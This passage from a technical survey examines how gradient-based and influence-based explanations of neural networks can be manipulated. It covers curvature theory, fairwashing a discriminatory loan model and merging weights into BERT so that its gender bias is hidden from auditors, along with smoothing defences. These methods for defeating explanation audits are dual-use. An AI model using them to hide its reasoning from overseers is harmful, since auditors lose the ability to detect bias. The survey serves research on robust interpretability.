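Mehrpanah and colleagues found the opposite order for the same two architectures using a directed search. Their measure is the distance between the two maps after scaling each to length 1, minus a penalty for changes in the output. It averaged 0.61 for ResNet-50 and 0.11 for ViT-B/16. If the penalty is negligible, these values correspond to angles of about 35 and 6 degrees between the maps. They had replaced GELU with ReLU in the transformer, so a smooth activation can't explain its greater stability.

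The two studies differ in almost everything else. Nishankar and colleagues used networks already trained on ImageNet, whereas Mehrpanah and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on ten classes, and their transformer reached only 67% accuracy. Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that the learning rate strongly affected how stable the explanations were. Architecture alone is therefore a poor guide to how easily a network's explanations change, and a user would have to test the particular trained network.

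Some recent searches do not need the network's derivatives, so they can be used even where the second derivative is zero. In *eXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) assumed that the attacker can see only predictions and explanations, not weights or gradients. In a single step, they blended faint traces of a photograph from the network's second-choice class into the original image. On ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, this changed saliency maps, integrated gradients and a variant of DeepLIFT more than random noise of the same nominal strength did, and the effect was larger on the transformer. The comparison slightly favours their method because the blended images differed a little more from the originals than the noisy images did. The strongest settings also produced visible changes.

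Targeted changes also work on models that connect images with text. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) studies three versions of CLIP, which matches photographs to descriptions. The paper's heatmaps show how similar each patch of the image is to a word, so they do not involve gradients. In one example, changing a photograph of a bench shifted the heatmap towards the ground, while the model still predicted "bench".

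On ImageNet, the probabilities changed by at most 0.004. The overlap between the patches highlighted before and after the input change, measured as the number highlighted in both maps divided by the number highlighted in either, was between 0.45 and 0.55. If both maps highlight the same number of patches, they share roughly two thirds of them. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, the overlap was 0.73 to 0.87, so most of the original explanation remained.

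## Curvature as an account of why explanations can be moved

A manipulated image has nearly the same output as the original but a very different gradient. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* explains this geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, just as a contour line on a hiking map joins points of equal height. The gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour. The more sharply the contour bends, the more the uphill direction changes over a short walk along it, even though the height stays the same. So if a small step along the surface changes the explanation a lot, the surface must bend sharply there.

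### Curvature and distance along the surface

The contours of max(x₁, x₂), the maximum of two sensor readings, bend abruptly at a single point. The contour for an output of 0.501 is a vertical and a horizontal line that meet at a right angle at (0.501, 0.501). The inputs (0.501, 0.500) and (0.500, 0.501) have completely different gradients because they lie on different sides of this corner, which softplus rounds.

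The curvature of a curve is the angle, in radians, through which its perpendicular turns per unit of distance. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r. On a surface, curvature depends on direction. A cylinder of radius r has curvature 1/r around its circumference and 0 along its length, and these two values are its principal curvatures. A network with d input features has surfaces of d − 1 dimensions, which have d − 1 principal curvatures, including the fastest and slowest rates of turning. The geodesic distance between two inputs is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on the surface.

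In symbols, let f be the output and n(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ the gradient scaled to length 1. This scaling keeps the ratios between pixel scores, so the heatmap looks the same. For two directions u and v along the surface, let

B(u, v) = u·Hv / ‖∇f(x)‖,

where H is the Hessian with respect to the input. The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of B, up to a sign convention. For the softplus version of the maximum, the curvature is greatest in the middle of the bend, where it equals β/√2. That is about 71 for β = 100 and 7,071 for β = 10,000.

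### The theorem and its proof

Let x and x′ be two inputs on the same surface of a softplus network, and let d(x, x′) be their geodesic distance. The theorem states that

‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ |κ|·d(x, x′) ≤ βC·d(x, x′),

where κ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value in a neighbourhood that contains both inputs. The surface must be connected within this neighbourhood, and the gradient must have at least some length c > 0 everywhere on that part of it. The constant C depends on the weights and on c. The proof has four steps.

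1. Bound the Hessian. The slope of softplus is at most 1, and its second derivative is at most β/4. Differentiating the network twice then shows that the Frobenius norm of H, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most βK. Here K is a sum over layers, and the term for layer m is ‖W₁‖²⋯‖Wₘ‖² · ‖Wₘ₊₁‖⋯‖W_L‖. The weights up to layer m count twice because they affect both the gradient and how quickly the units in layer m move through their bend.
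2. Convert the Hessian into curvature. As the input moves in direction u along the surface, n changes at the rate Hu/‖∇f‖, plus a term from the changing length of the gradient. That term is perpendicular to the surface, so it drops out of B.
3. Bound the curvature. The largest principal curvature is at most the norm of H divided by the length of the gradient. Since this length is at least c, |κ| ≤ βK/c, and therefore C = K/c.
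4. Add up the turning. Over a short stretch of path, n turns by at most |κ| times the length of the stretch. Summing along the shortest path gives |κ|·d(x, x′).

The lower bound c is necessary because a very short gradient can change direction with almost no change in its entries. For example, a gradient that goes from (0.001, 0) to (0, 0.001) changes by only 0.0014 but turns 90 degrees.

The sensor example shows when the first inequality is useful. With β = 100, the two inputs are 0.0014 apart along the contour, so the limit is 71 × 0.0014, or about 0.1, close to the actual change in n of 0.0998. With β = 10,000, the path around the sharper bend is about 0.0019 long, so the limit is 13. The actual change is 1.41, and the limit is useless because two vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than 2.

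The first inequality is close to a definition, since curvature is the rate at which n turns. It implies that n can change a lot over a short path only if the curvature is high somewhere along it. For example, a manipulation that changes n by 1 over a path of length 0.01 must pass a point with a curvature of at least 100. The second inequality is more substantial, because it shows that β and the weights limit the curvature. This is only an upper limit, so a small value guarantees a stable explanation, but a large value does not show that the explanation is easy to change.

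*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, a follow-up paper by Dombrowski and colleagues, limits how much the gradient can change between two inputs. If the norm of the Hessian is at most H* everywhere, the gradient changes by at most H* times the length of any path between them. The path can be a straight line, so a long detour along a curved surface allows no extra change. This weakens the lesson they had drawn from the geodesic distance, which was that two similar images can be far apart along the surface and so seemed to have room for very different explanations. The newer result also covers manipulated images whose output shifts slightly, and it needs no lower bound on the gradient because the gradients are not scaled to length 1.

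### How large the constant is

The constant grows quickly with depth. If every weight matrix has a norm of 2, K is 112 for three layers and about 2.1 million for ten. The limit can therefore be far above the actual curvature. One softplus network in the follow-up paper, with β = 10 and six layers of weights, had an average weight norm of 11.24. If each layer had this norm, the theorem's limit on the Hessian norm would be about 11 trillion, while the measured average was 92. The comparison is rough, because the network was convolutional and the theorem covers fully connected ones, and because an average over images is lower than the worst case. Even so, the limit is too loose to certify an explanation from this network.

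The theorem is more useful as a guide to what should lower curvature. The same paper reports results for four networks trained without weight decay, with β ranging from 10 to 0.5. Their average weight norms were similar, between 27.8 and 30.0, so the theorem's limit on curvature should fall roughly in proportion to β. The measured Hessian norm fell 13-fold, from 504 to 39, as β fell 20-fold.

The Hessian norm can still be misleading when comparing networks whose gradients differ in length. The paper measured the correlation between gradient maps before and after adding noise to the image. With noise of 2.5% of the pixel range, a network with strong weight decay had a Hessian norm of 5.4 and a correlation of 0.66. A network trained with a curvature penalty instead had more stable explanations, with a correlation of 0.84, despite its larger Hessian norm of 8.5.

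A likely reason is that weight decay shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian, while correlation ignores the overall size of a map. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by dividing the norm of the Hessian by the length of the gradient. Multiplying a function by 10 multiplies both by 10, so the ratio stays the same. The theorem's principal curvatures are also divided by the length of the gradient, but they only cover directions along the surface.

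The ratio also shows more clearly how curvature builds up over layers. Suppose f applies functions f₁, …, f_L of one variable in turn. Then

f″/f′ = Σᵢ (fᵢ″/fᵢ′) · fᵢ₋₁′⋯f₁′.

Each layer's bend, fᵢ″/fᵢ′, is multiplied by the slopes of all earlier layers, and the products are added. (The lemma as printed by Srinivas and colleagues has one slope too many in each product.) If ten layers each have a bend of 1 and a slope of 2, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023, compared with 10 if each slope is 1. For softplus, the bend is at most β, so a small β limits each layer's bend but not the slopes that multiply it.

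### Large weights undo a smooth activation

For any positive number k,

softplus_β(kz) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βkz)) = k · (1/(βk)) log(1 + exp(βkz)) = k · softplus_βk(z).

With β = 1 and k = 100, a unit whose weights and bias are 100 times as large bends as sharply as a unit with β = 100. The only other difference is that its output is 100 times as large, which the next layer can correct.

The same trick works for a whole network. A network with β = 100 and no activation function on its last layer can be converted to β = 1 by multiplying the first layer's weights and all hidden biases by 100 and dividing the last layer's weights by 100. The new network computes the same function, so its gradients and explanations are the same for every input. The theorem's limit also stays the same, because β falls by a factor of 100 while K rises by the same factor. K rises because the first layer's norm is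 squared in it and the last layer's is not.

A smooth activation therefore does not by itself make a smooth network. In the follow-up paper, training did not rescale the weights in this way. Such rescaling would have concentrated large weights in the first layer, but the fifth layer had the largest norm in every trained network examined for this.

The paper also states its Hessian bound for any activation with bounded first and second derivatives. GELU's second derivative peaks at about 0.80, the same as softplus with β = 3.2. GELU's slope reaches 1.13, compared with 1 for softplus, and this excess compounds with depth, by a factor of up to 1.13¹⁰, or 3.4, in a six-layer network. By this measure GELU is only moderately smooth, and the weights matter as much as they do for softplus. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that it is unclear how much smoothing the activation would help transformers that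 already use GELU.

### Extending the bound to ReLU

As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound on the Hessian goes to infinity. The theorem therefore gives no finite bound for the ReLU networks on which Dombrowski and colleagues demonstrated their manipulations. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also contrasts ReLU's unbounded second derivative with softplus's bounded one.

The follow-up paper closes this gap by treating ReLU's second derivative as a spike. The slope of softplus rises from 0 to 1, so the area under its second derivative is 1 for every β. As β goes to infinity, the second derivative becomes a Dirac delta, a spike at zero with infinite height, no width and an area of 1. The Hessian appears in the bound only inside an integral along a path, and the integral over a spike is finite and equals the jump in the gradient at the kink.

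The paper works through this for

f(x) = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2) + ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/√2).

The path starts where only the second unit is on and the gradient is (0.71, −0.71). At the first kink, the first unit switches on and adds (0.71, 0.71). At the second kink, the second unit switches off and removes (0.71, −0.71). The two spikes together contribute (0, 1.41), which is the difference between the gradients at the two ends.

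For a general fully connected network, let P be the product of the norms of all the weight matrices. By the extended theorem, if the output stays constant along the path, the squared change in the gradient is at most P² times the number of kinks on the path. This bound no longer depends on distance, so it is the same for a tiny step across a kink as for a long one.

Another inequality in the same paper makes this result much less useful. It implies that the gradient of a ReLU network is never longer than P, so two gradients differ by at most 2P, and their squared difference is at most 4P². Once the path crosses four kinks, the extended theorem adds nothing to this limit. Since trained networks often have kinks extremely close to the data, most manipulations probably cross more than four.

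The paper concludes that weight decay provably makes the explanations of ReLU networks more robust. Smaller weights lower the limit, but this doesn't necessarily make a heatmap more stable. For example, halving the last layer's weights halves every gradient and every change in it, but doesn't change the pixels' relative scores.

### Ghorbani's Hessian analysis

Ghorbani and colleagues had already related fragile explanations to the Hessian, using the approximation that a small change δ in the input changes the gradient by Hδ. Their simplest model is a smooth function q of a weighted sum, f(x) = q(w·x). Every feature's score then changes by the same proportion, (w·δ)q″/q′. If each pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal in size and the weight vector has length 1, that sum is the square root of the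 number of features, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph.

The model explains why high dimensions matter, but not how an explanation can point to different features. If every score grows by 20%, the map keeps its pattern, and if the scores are scaled to add up to 1, as Ghorbani and colleagues do, the map doesn't change at all. The surfaces of equal output are flat because w·x is constant on each of them, so every principal curvature is zero even though the Hessian is not. The geometric account therefore correctly predicts that the pattern stays the same.

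This qualifies a claim by Mehrpanah and colleagues that the two analyses are equivalent up to normalization. Their analysis uses the graph of the function, with the output as an extra dimension, instead of a surface of equal output. The graph of q(w·x) is curved because a graph's curvature also includes changes in the gradient's length, which do not affect the relative scores.

In a second model by Ghorbani and colleagues, the explanation can change direction. The model adds up several hidden units whose weight vectors are at right angles to one another. The gradient combines all these vectors, but it changes fastest along just one of them. If 100 units contribute about equally, that vector is at an angle of about 84 degrees to the gradient. Moving along it changes the explanation fastest but changes the output only a tenth as fast as moving along the gradient would.

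### Wang's Lipschitz account

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) defines an attribution method as robust around an input x, with constant λ, if moving from x to any nearby input changes the method's attribution map by at most λ times the distance moved. This definition applies to any attribution method, while the curvature theorem covers only the gradient.

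Their first theorem states that if the output is Lipschitz with constant L, the gradient map is robust with λ of order L. This cannot hold in general, because a limit on the slope does not limit how fast the slope changes. The maximum of two readings never has a slope above 1, yet its gradient changes by 1.41 between two inputs that are 0.0014 apart, about 1,000 times the distance. For inputs ten times closer to the kink, the factor is about 10,000.

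The proof in fact gives λ ≤ 2L/r, where r is the distance from x to the nearby input with the largest relative change in gradient. In a ReLU network, that input can lie just beyond the nearest kink. In the MNIST network that Lee and colleagues studied, the median distance to a kink was 0.0006. If r were that small, the bound would be more than 3,000 times L. The proof also relies on a lemma that requires a continuous gradient, although the paper assumes ReLU networks.

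Another theorem by Wang and colleagues bounds the change in the gradient by the distance moved times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian. This is the worst case of Ghorbani's approximation, and it requires a twice-differentiable function. To apply it to ReLU networks, Wang and colleagues use the Hessian of the training loss. With two classes, this Hessian is p(1 − p)·aaᵀ, where p is the probability of one class and a is the difference between the gradients of the two raw scores. Like the second derivative of the log-probability that Mehrpanah and colleagues use in their search, it leaves out the kinks. It also shrinks as the network becomes more confident, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999. A small value therefore doesn't show that the explanation of the raw score is stable.

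Their result for SmoothGrad does apply to ReLU networks. They show that SmoothGrad's averaged gradient is the gradient of a blurred version of f. If |f| never exceeds F and the noise has standard deviation σ, then λ ≤ 2F/σ². For a class probability, F is 1, so with σ = 0.1 an input change of length 0.001 can alter the map by at most 0.2. This limit does not depend on the weights, the depth or the number of kinks. Wang and colleagues also derive a noise level above which it is lower than the limit for the plain gradient, but a lower upper limit does not prove that SmoothGrad is more stable for a given network.

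If geometry is the common cause, a manipulation aimed at one gradient-based method should often affect others. Wang and colleagues tested this on 200 ImageNet images with ResNet-50. Changes aimed only at the plain gradient also altered integrated gradients, and had a smaller effect on two methods that average over noisy inputs. This supports the geometric account for methods built on the gradient.

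## Manipulation that does not depend on kinks

The curvature theorem limits how much a network's gradient can change between two inputs, but it doesn't determine the gradient at either one. Training often leaves much of the gradient undetermined too. Two models can therefore give the same outputs on all realistic data and still have different explanations, even if neither has kinks.

### Why training leaves the gradient underdetermined

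Training adjusts the outputs on the training examples, so it mainly affects the slope in directions in which those examples differ. Photographs differ in relatively few directions. Shifting an object slightly or brightening the scene gives another plausible photograph, but changing every pixel independently gives noise. Researchers call the set of realistic inputs the data manifold and usually assume it has far fewer dimensions than the inputs have features.

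A linear model with two features is enough to show the problem. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity and always agree, so x₁ = x₂ in all the data, and the correct output is three times the reading. All three models in the table then give the correct output on all the data.

| Model | Output at (2, 2) | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ | 6 | (3, 0) | (6, 0) |
| 3x₂ | 6 | (0, 3) | (0, 6) |
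| 103x₁ − 100x₂ | 6 | (103, −100) | (206, −200) |

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores as gradient × input. These scores add up to 6 for every model, so completeness doesn't help choose between the models. The models have no curvature, so their gradients are stable, and each gradient correctly describes its own model. If the first sensor failed and read 0 while the second still read 2, the outputs would be 0, 6 and −200. The data determine only the slope along the line x₁ = x₂, where raising both readings by 1 raises every model's output by 3.

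Real data rarely lie exactly on such a line, and small deviations rule out the more extreme models. If the readings differ by 0.01, the first and third models' outputs differ by 1, which would raise the loss noticeably. But the first two models' outputs differ by only 0.03, so training would hardly favour one over the other.

### Hiding a model's reasons

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) shows how a developer can exploit this freedom deliberately, using the example of a bank. The bank decides on loans by logistic regression with the linear score 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient therefore exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds the applicant's taxes as a third feature, which always equals 0.4 × income. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can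 add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision.

The weights for gender, income and taxes are now 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000. For an applicant with an income of 1, gradient × input gives 400.1 for income and −400 for taxes. These two attributions nearly cancel, but they make the attribution of ±0.9 for gender look negligible. An auditor could still detect the manipulation by entering taxes that don't match the income. Raising taxes by 0.002 changes the model's output by 2, slightly more than changing the applicant's gender does.

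Anders and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any classifier and any target explanation, there is another classifier with the same outputs on the whole data manifold but a gradient close to the target. The construction adds a term that is zero on the manifold and changes away from it with whatever slope the target requires. If the manifold has d dimensions and the input has D features, the mean squared difference between the new gradient and the target is at most d/D, once both are scaled so that no entry exceeds 0.5 in size. For d = 10 and D = 1,024, the limit is about 0.01. The new classifier is smooth if the original is. However, the theorem assumes that the data lie exactly on the manifold, and it doesn't show that training can find such a classifier.

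Anders and colleagues therefore trained manipulated copies of image networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The training loss penalized differences between the copy's outputs and the original network's, and between the new explanations and a target shaped like the number 42. The new explanations had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the manipulation also worked on test images. A single manipulated network altered the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients explanations. The CIFAR-10 network was VGG-16, which normally uses ReLU, so kinks may have contributed here. The bank example is better evidence that manipulation can succeed without them.

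In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Wang, Tuyls and colleagues manipulated BERT, which uses the smooth activation GELU. They trained a smaller network to give every class the same score but have a large gradient for a chosen word, such as the first word of the text. They combined this network with the original model by placing the two sets of weights side by side in each layer and adding the outputs. The result is a single, larger BERT model.

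The merged model made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time when classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows how often the first word received the highest score. For the last column, the original model was also trained to have small gradients before merging.

| Explanation | Original | Merged | Merged, original's gradients reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
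| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

The effect was weaker for question answering, where the first word had the highest gradient × input score 49% of the time, up from 0.5%. Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians', deliberately using gender-biased data, and then manipulated it. The first word then had the highest gradient × input score in 97% of cases, up from 6%, which could hide the bias from an auditor.

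GELU did not prevent this. Text may be especially easy to manipulate because a language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and most small changes to that list produce one that matches no word. The added network can therefore be steep at every real word without affecting any prediction. Integrated gradients was harder to manipulate, probably because it depends on the output along a whole path, where the added network contributes little. However, Anders and colleagues manipulated integrated gradients too, using a different attack.

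Explanation methods that use no gradients can also be manipulated. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on LIME and KernelSHAP, which explain a prediction by observing the model's outputs for many altered versions of the input. These versions are often unrealistic, so a developer can train a model that discriminates on real cases but behaves harmlessly on the altered ones.

### Projecting the explanation onto the data

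As a defence, Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that points along the data manifold. In the sensor example, projecting any of the three gradients onto the line x₁ = x₂ gives (1.5, 1.5). In the bank example, the projected weights are about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03) both before and after the manipulation, so gender is again clearly the most important feature.

For images, the directions along the manifold have to be estimated. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. The images in CIFAR-10 were too far apart for this, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and used the directions in which its reconstructions can vary. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and they expect larger datasets such as ImageNet to be harder. The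 projected explanations of the original and manipulated networks looked very similar. On FashionMNIST, the projected explanations were still considerably harder to manipulate when the attacker trained a network to change them.

The projection also removes genuine information. The models 3x₁ and 3x₂ respond in opposite ways when one sensor fails, but their projected explanations are identical. This is appropriate if the user wants to know how a model uses realistic data, but not if they need to know what it would do with faulty or deliberately altered inputs.

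### Ordinary training and the data manifold

A gradient can point mostly off the data manifold without any manipulation. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, using 1,024-pixel images of digits. They had generated each image from ten numbers, so they knew the exact manifold. They projected the gradient onto the ten directions along the manifold and divided the projection's length by the gradient's. A random vector would score about √(10/1,024), or 0.1.

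For a network with over 99% test accuracy, the fraction of the gradient's length that lay along the manifold averaged 0.31, which is only about a tenth of its squared length. For gradient × input, the average was 0.40. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, raised the average for the plain gradient to 0.68. In ordinary training, the fraction started at the random level, rose quickly and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely.

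Higher accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a better-aligned gradient. Bordt and colleagues prove this with a classification problem that a very wide ReLU network solves perfectly. The network's gradient lies entirely along the manifold for nearly half of the inputs and at right angles to the manifold for nearly half. The network in this theorem has kinks, but the sensor example shows that misalignment doesn't require them.

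Bordt and colleagues' central hypothesis is that explanations are more meaningful the more closely they align with the data manifold. In a user study, participants compared pairs of explanations for the same digit and judged the better-aligned one more structured 315 times and the other one 143 times. This is evidence about how explanations look to people, not about how faithful they are to the network. A random vector along the manifold would look structured but reveal nothing about the network, so Bordt and colleagues treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient. Whether it is even necessary depends on the purpose of the explanation, because the part of the gradient that points off the manifold shows how the network would react to unrealistic inputs.

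### Why smoothness is still recommended

In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas generalises from such results, arguing that training fits a model's outputs, whereas explanations often depend on its internals, and different internals can produce the same outputs. Two models can agree on infinitely many inputs and still have very different gradients. A reader refined this claim in a comment on the essay, saying that the models agree almost everywhere that matters and the explanations measure their behaviour elsewhere.

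Srinivas nonetheless recommends making models as smooth and robust as possible, arguing that this leaves less of the gradient arbitrary. The sensor example shows how this could work. Weight decay favours small weights, and among the linear models that fit the data, 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ has the smallest sum of squared weights and a gradient that lies exactly along the data.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju extend this argument to neural networks in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023). The squared length of the gradient is the sum of a part along the manifold and a part off it. The network needs some of the first part to tell the classes apart, but a penalty on the total can shrink the second part with little effect on how well the network fits the labels. Their experiments with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 agree with this. As they strengthened the penalty, the network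 first became less sensitive to changes that led off the manifold, while its sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. With a still stronger penalty, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

Smoothness in this sense means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output, which a smooth activation does not guarantee. The model 103x₁ − 100x₂ has no curvature, but a tiny difference between the sensor readings x₁ and x₂ changes its output considerably. Penalizing the length of the gradient removes such steep slopes, but replacing ReLU with softplus does not. The penalty only works if the developer applies it, and a developer who wants to hide something has no reason to do so.

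### Changing the model to change influence scores

Explanations that trace a model's predictions to its training examples can be manipulated in the same way. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* considers a company that trains a model and pays data suppliers according to their influence scores. The company wants to favour one supplier without changing the data or faking the calculation, so it looks for different model weights that give similar accuracy but a higher score for that supplier's training example.

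The models were logistic regressions on 2,048 features per image from a fixed ResNet50 network. Logistic regression is smooth in its weights, and any kinks in ResNet50 are irrelevant because the features never change. For each of 50 randomly chosen training images, the attack adjusted the weights to raise that image's influence and lower the influence of every image ranked above it. The attack counted as successful if the image ranked first afterward. The table shows the success rates.

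| Images | Success with accuracy loss of at most 3% | Success with no limit | Accuracy loss with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64% | 90% | 5.7% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 88% | 94% | 5.4% |
| Caltech-101 | 74% | 85% | 3.8% |

Giving the chosen image more weight in training was never enough to move it to first place. The paper proves that the attack has limits too, since for some datasets no logistic regression model can bring a particular example near the top. An auditor could also check whether the weights are at a minimum of the training loss, as influence functions assume.

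A second, even simpler attack multiplies all the weights by a constant. This changes the model's confidence but never its predicted labels. With two classes, the influence of a training example is proportional to its prediction error, which is σ(−m) if the score is on the correct side of zero by m. For two examples with m = 0.1 and m = 1, the errors are 0.475 and 0.269, a ratio of 1.8. Multiplying the weights by 10 changes the errors to 0.269 and 0.000045, a ratio of about 5,900. Borderline examples therefore count for far more in the ranking, although the inverse Hessian also changes.

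The paper applied this scaling to a procedure that reweights training data using influence scores to make a second model fairer. On three standard fairness datasets, the attack increased the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions by up to 16%, while the second model's accuracy stayed similar.

### Changing the data to earn more credit

A supplier who controls only its own data can also raise its score. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, assume that a developer pays for the 100 training examples with the highest scores for each validation example. The attacker makes small changes to its examples before handing them over, and keeps their labels. The study tests two methods:

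- The Shadow Attack trains substitute models on similar data and changes the examples to increase their Grad-Dot scores on those models.
- The Outlier Attack needs only the predictions of an earlier version of the developer's model. It changes each example so that the model becomes less confident of the correct label, because examples with a high loss tend to have long gradients and therefore high influence.

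The table shows the attacker's share of the credit after each attack as a percentage of its share without the attack, so 200% means the share doubled. Data Shapley scores an example by how much adding it to various subsets of the data improves performance, and TRAK compares compressed parameter gradients.

| Model and data | Score | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | Influence function | 456% | 644% |
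| Fully connected network, Digits | Data Shapley | 286% | 195% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | TRAK | 417% | 596% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 217% | 185% |
| Small language model, Shakespeare | TRAK | not tested | 263% |

The largest increase was for logistic regression, the only model in the table certain to have no kinks. The attacker supplied about 1% of the data, and the Outlier Attack raised the attacker's share of the credit from 1.0% to 6.3%. Random noise of the same size left the share at 1.0%. Grad-Dot has the same weakness. A score that ignores gradient length, such as Grad-Cos, might resist the Outlier Attack better, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

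Influence functions can also be inaccurate for smooth models. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) finds that they often underestimate the effect of removing examples, even for logistic regression, particularly when the number of parameters is close to or exceeds the number of examples. An attacker can use this error to add harmful training data that a check based on influence functions would miss but the paper's rescaled version would detect.

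A memorization score, which can be calculated without gradients, measures how much more often a model labels a training example correctly when training includes that example. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) shows that a data seller can raise such scores by replacing an image with its pseudoinverse, a generalization of the matrix inverse. The seller does not need to know exactly how the data marketplace calculates the score.

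*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* examines training in which ten participants keep their data private and send only updates to a shared model. Each has images from only some classes. The attacker generates synthetic images for classes it lacks and adjusts them so its update resembles the model's overall direction of progress. The main measure of credit is a Shapley value, which depends on how much each update improves the shared model.

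With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attacker's share of the credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, moving the attacker from last place to second. The model's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.6%. A standard defence that discards unusual updates almost never caught the attacker.

Some of this extra credit may be deserved. With a wider residual network on CIFAR-10, the attack raised accuracy from 70.1% to 77.2%, so the synthetic images may have helped. But on FashionMNIST, the same type of network's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 60.1%, and the attacker's share still rose from 0 to 8.9%. A participant's score can therefore rise even when the final model is worse.

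### What a smooth activation could change

Smooth activations can reduce one cause of unreliable explanations, the jump in the gradient at a kink, if the transition is wide enough and large weights don't sharpen it again. Smoothness might also make the attack on BERT harder. A network that is steep at every input but gives nearly the same output everywhere has to bend between inputs, so a strict limit on curvature would restrict such a network. GELU alone doesn't impose that limit, because the weights can grow.

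Smooth activations can't determine a model's slope in directions that the data don't cover, so they would not have exposed the bank's discrimination. They also can't stop a company from choosing weights that favour one supplier, or a supplier from submitting examples with unusually large gradients, because both attacks worked on logistic regression, which has no kinks. Memorization scores and Shapley values don't use the model's gradient.

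The experiments on neural networks do not show how much kinks add to these problems. None of them compared ReLU with a smooth activation in otherwise identical networks, so a ReLU network's explanations may be easier to manipulate than those of a smooth one.

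## Smoothing the explanation while leaving the model unchanged

People who have to explain a finished model often can't retrain it, so several methods smooth only the explanation. Some average the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and others compute it on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU. Either way, the original network still makes the predictions. Smoothing usually makes explanations more stable, but researchers disagree about whether a smoothed explanation still describes the original network.

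### SmoothGrad

To explain an input x, SmoothGrad draws n noise vectors ε₁, …, εₙ, whose entries are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation s. It computes the input gradient at each noisy copy and averages the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ)

This takes n gradient computations instead of one. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a noise level s of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses a noise level of 5% to 20% and about 50 samples. The same procedure can average other maps, such as those from integrated gradients.

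Smilkov's group judged the maps by eye because nobody knows the correct map for a photograph. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps looked more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients, especially when the object had a uniform background. These judgments don't show whether the maps are faithful to the model.

With few samples, the average is noisy. In the earlier example of the maximum of two sensor readings, with s = 0.01, the exact average gradient is (0.53, 0.47) at (0.501, 0.500) and (0.47, 0.53) at (0.500, 0.501), so smoothing has almost removed the jump. But with 50 samples each entry has a standard error of 0.07, which is more than the remaining difference between the two inputs. Halving this error takes four times as many samples. The number of features has much less effect on the sample size needed. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of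 Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that a sample size proportional to the logarithm of the number of features is enough.

The noise also moves the copies far from the original image. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has about 150,000 values, so with a pixel range of 0 to 1 and s = 0.1, nearly every noisy copy is at a Euclidean distance of about 39 from the original. Many copies also contain values outside the pixel range. For example, noise pushes each colour value of a pure white pixel above the maximum half the time. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *AdaptGrad* that users usually set s by hand or by a rule of thumb, and that smoothing then adds its own noise to the explanation, which they link to these out-of-range samples.

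### β-smoothing

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* proposes β-smoothing, which follows from its theorem that a smaller β lowers the limit on curvature. The method copies the trained network, replaces every ReLU in the copy with softplus, and computes the explanation on the copy. This takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 works well. For explanations other than the gradient, such as LRP, the method applies their usual rules to the copy.

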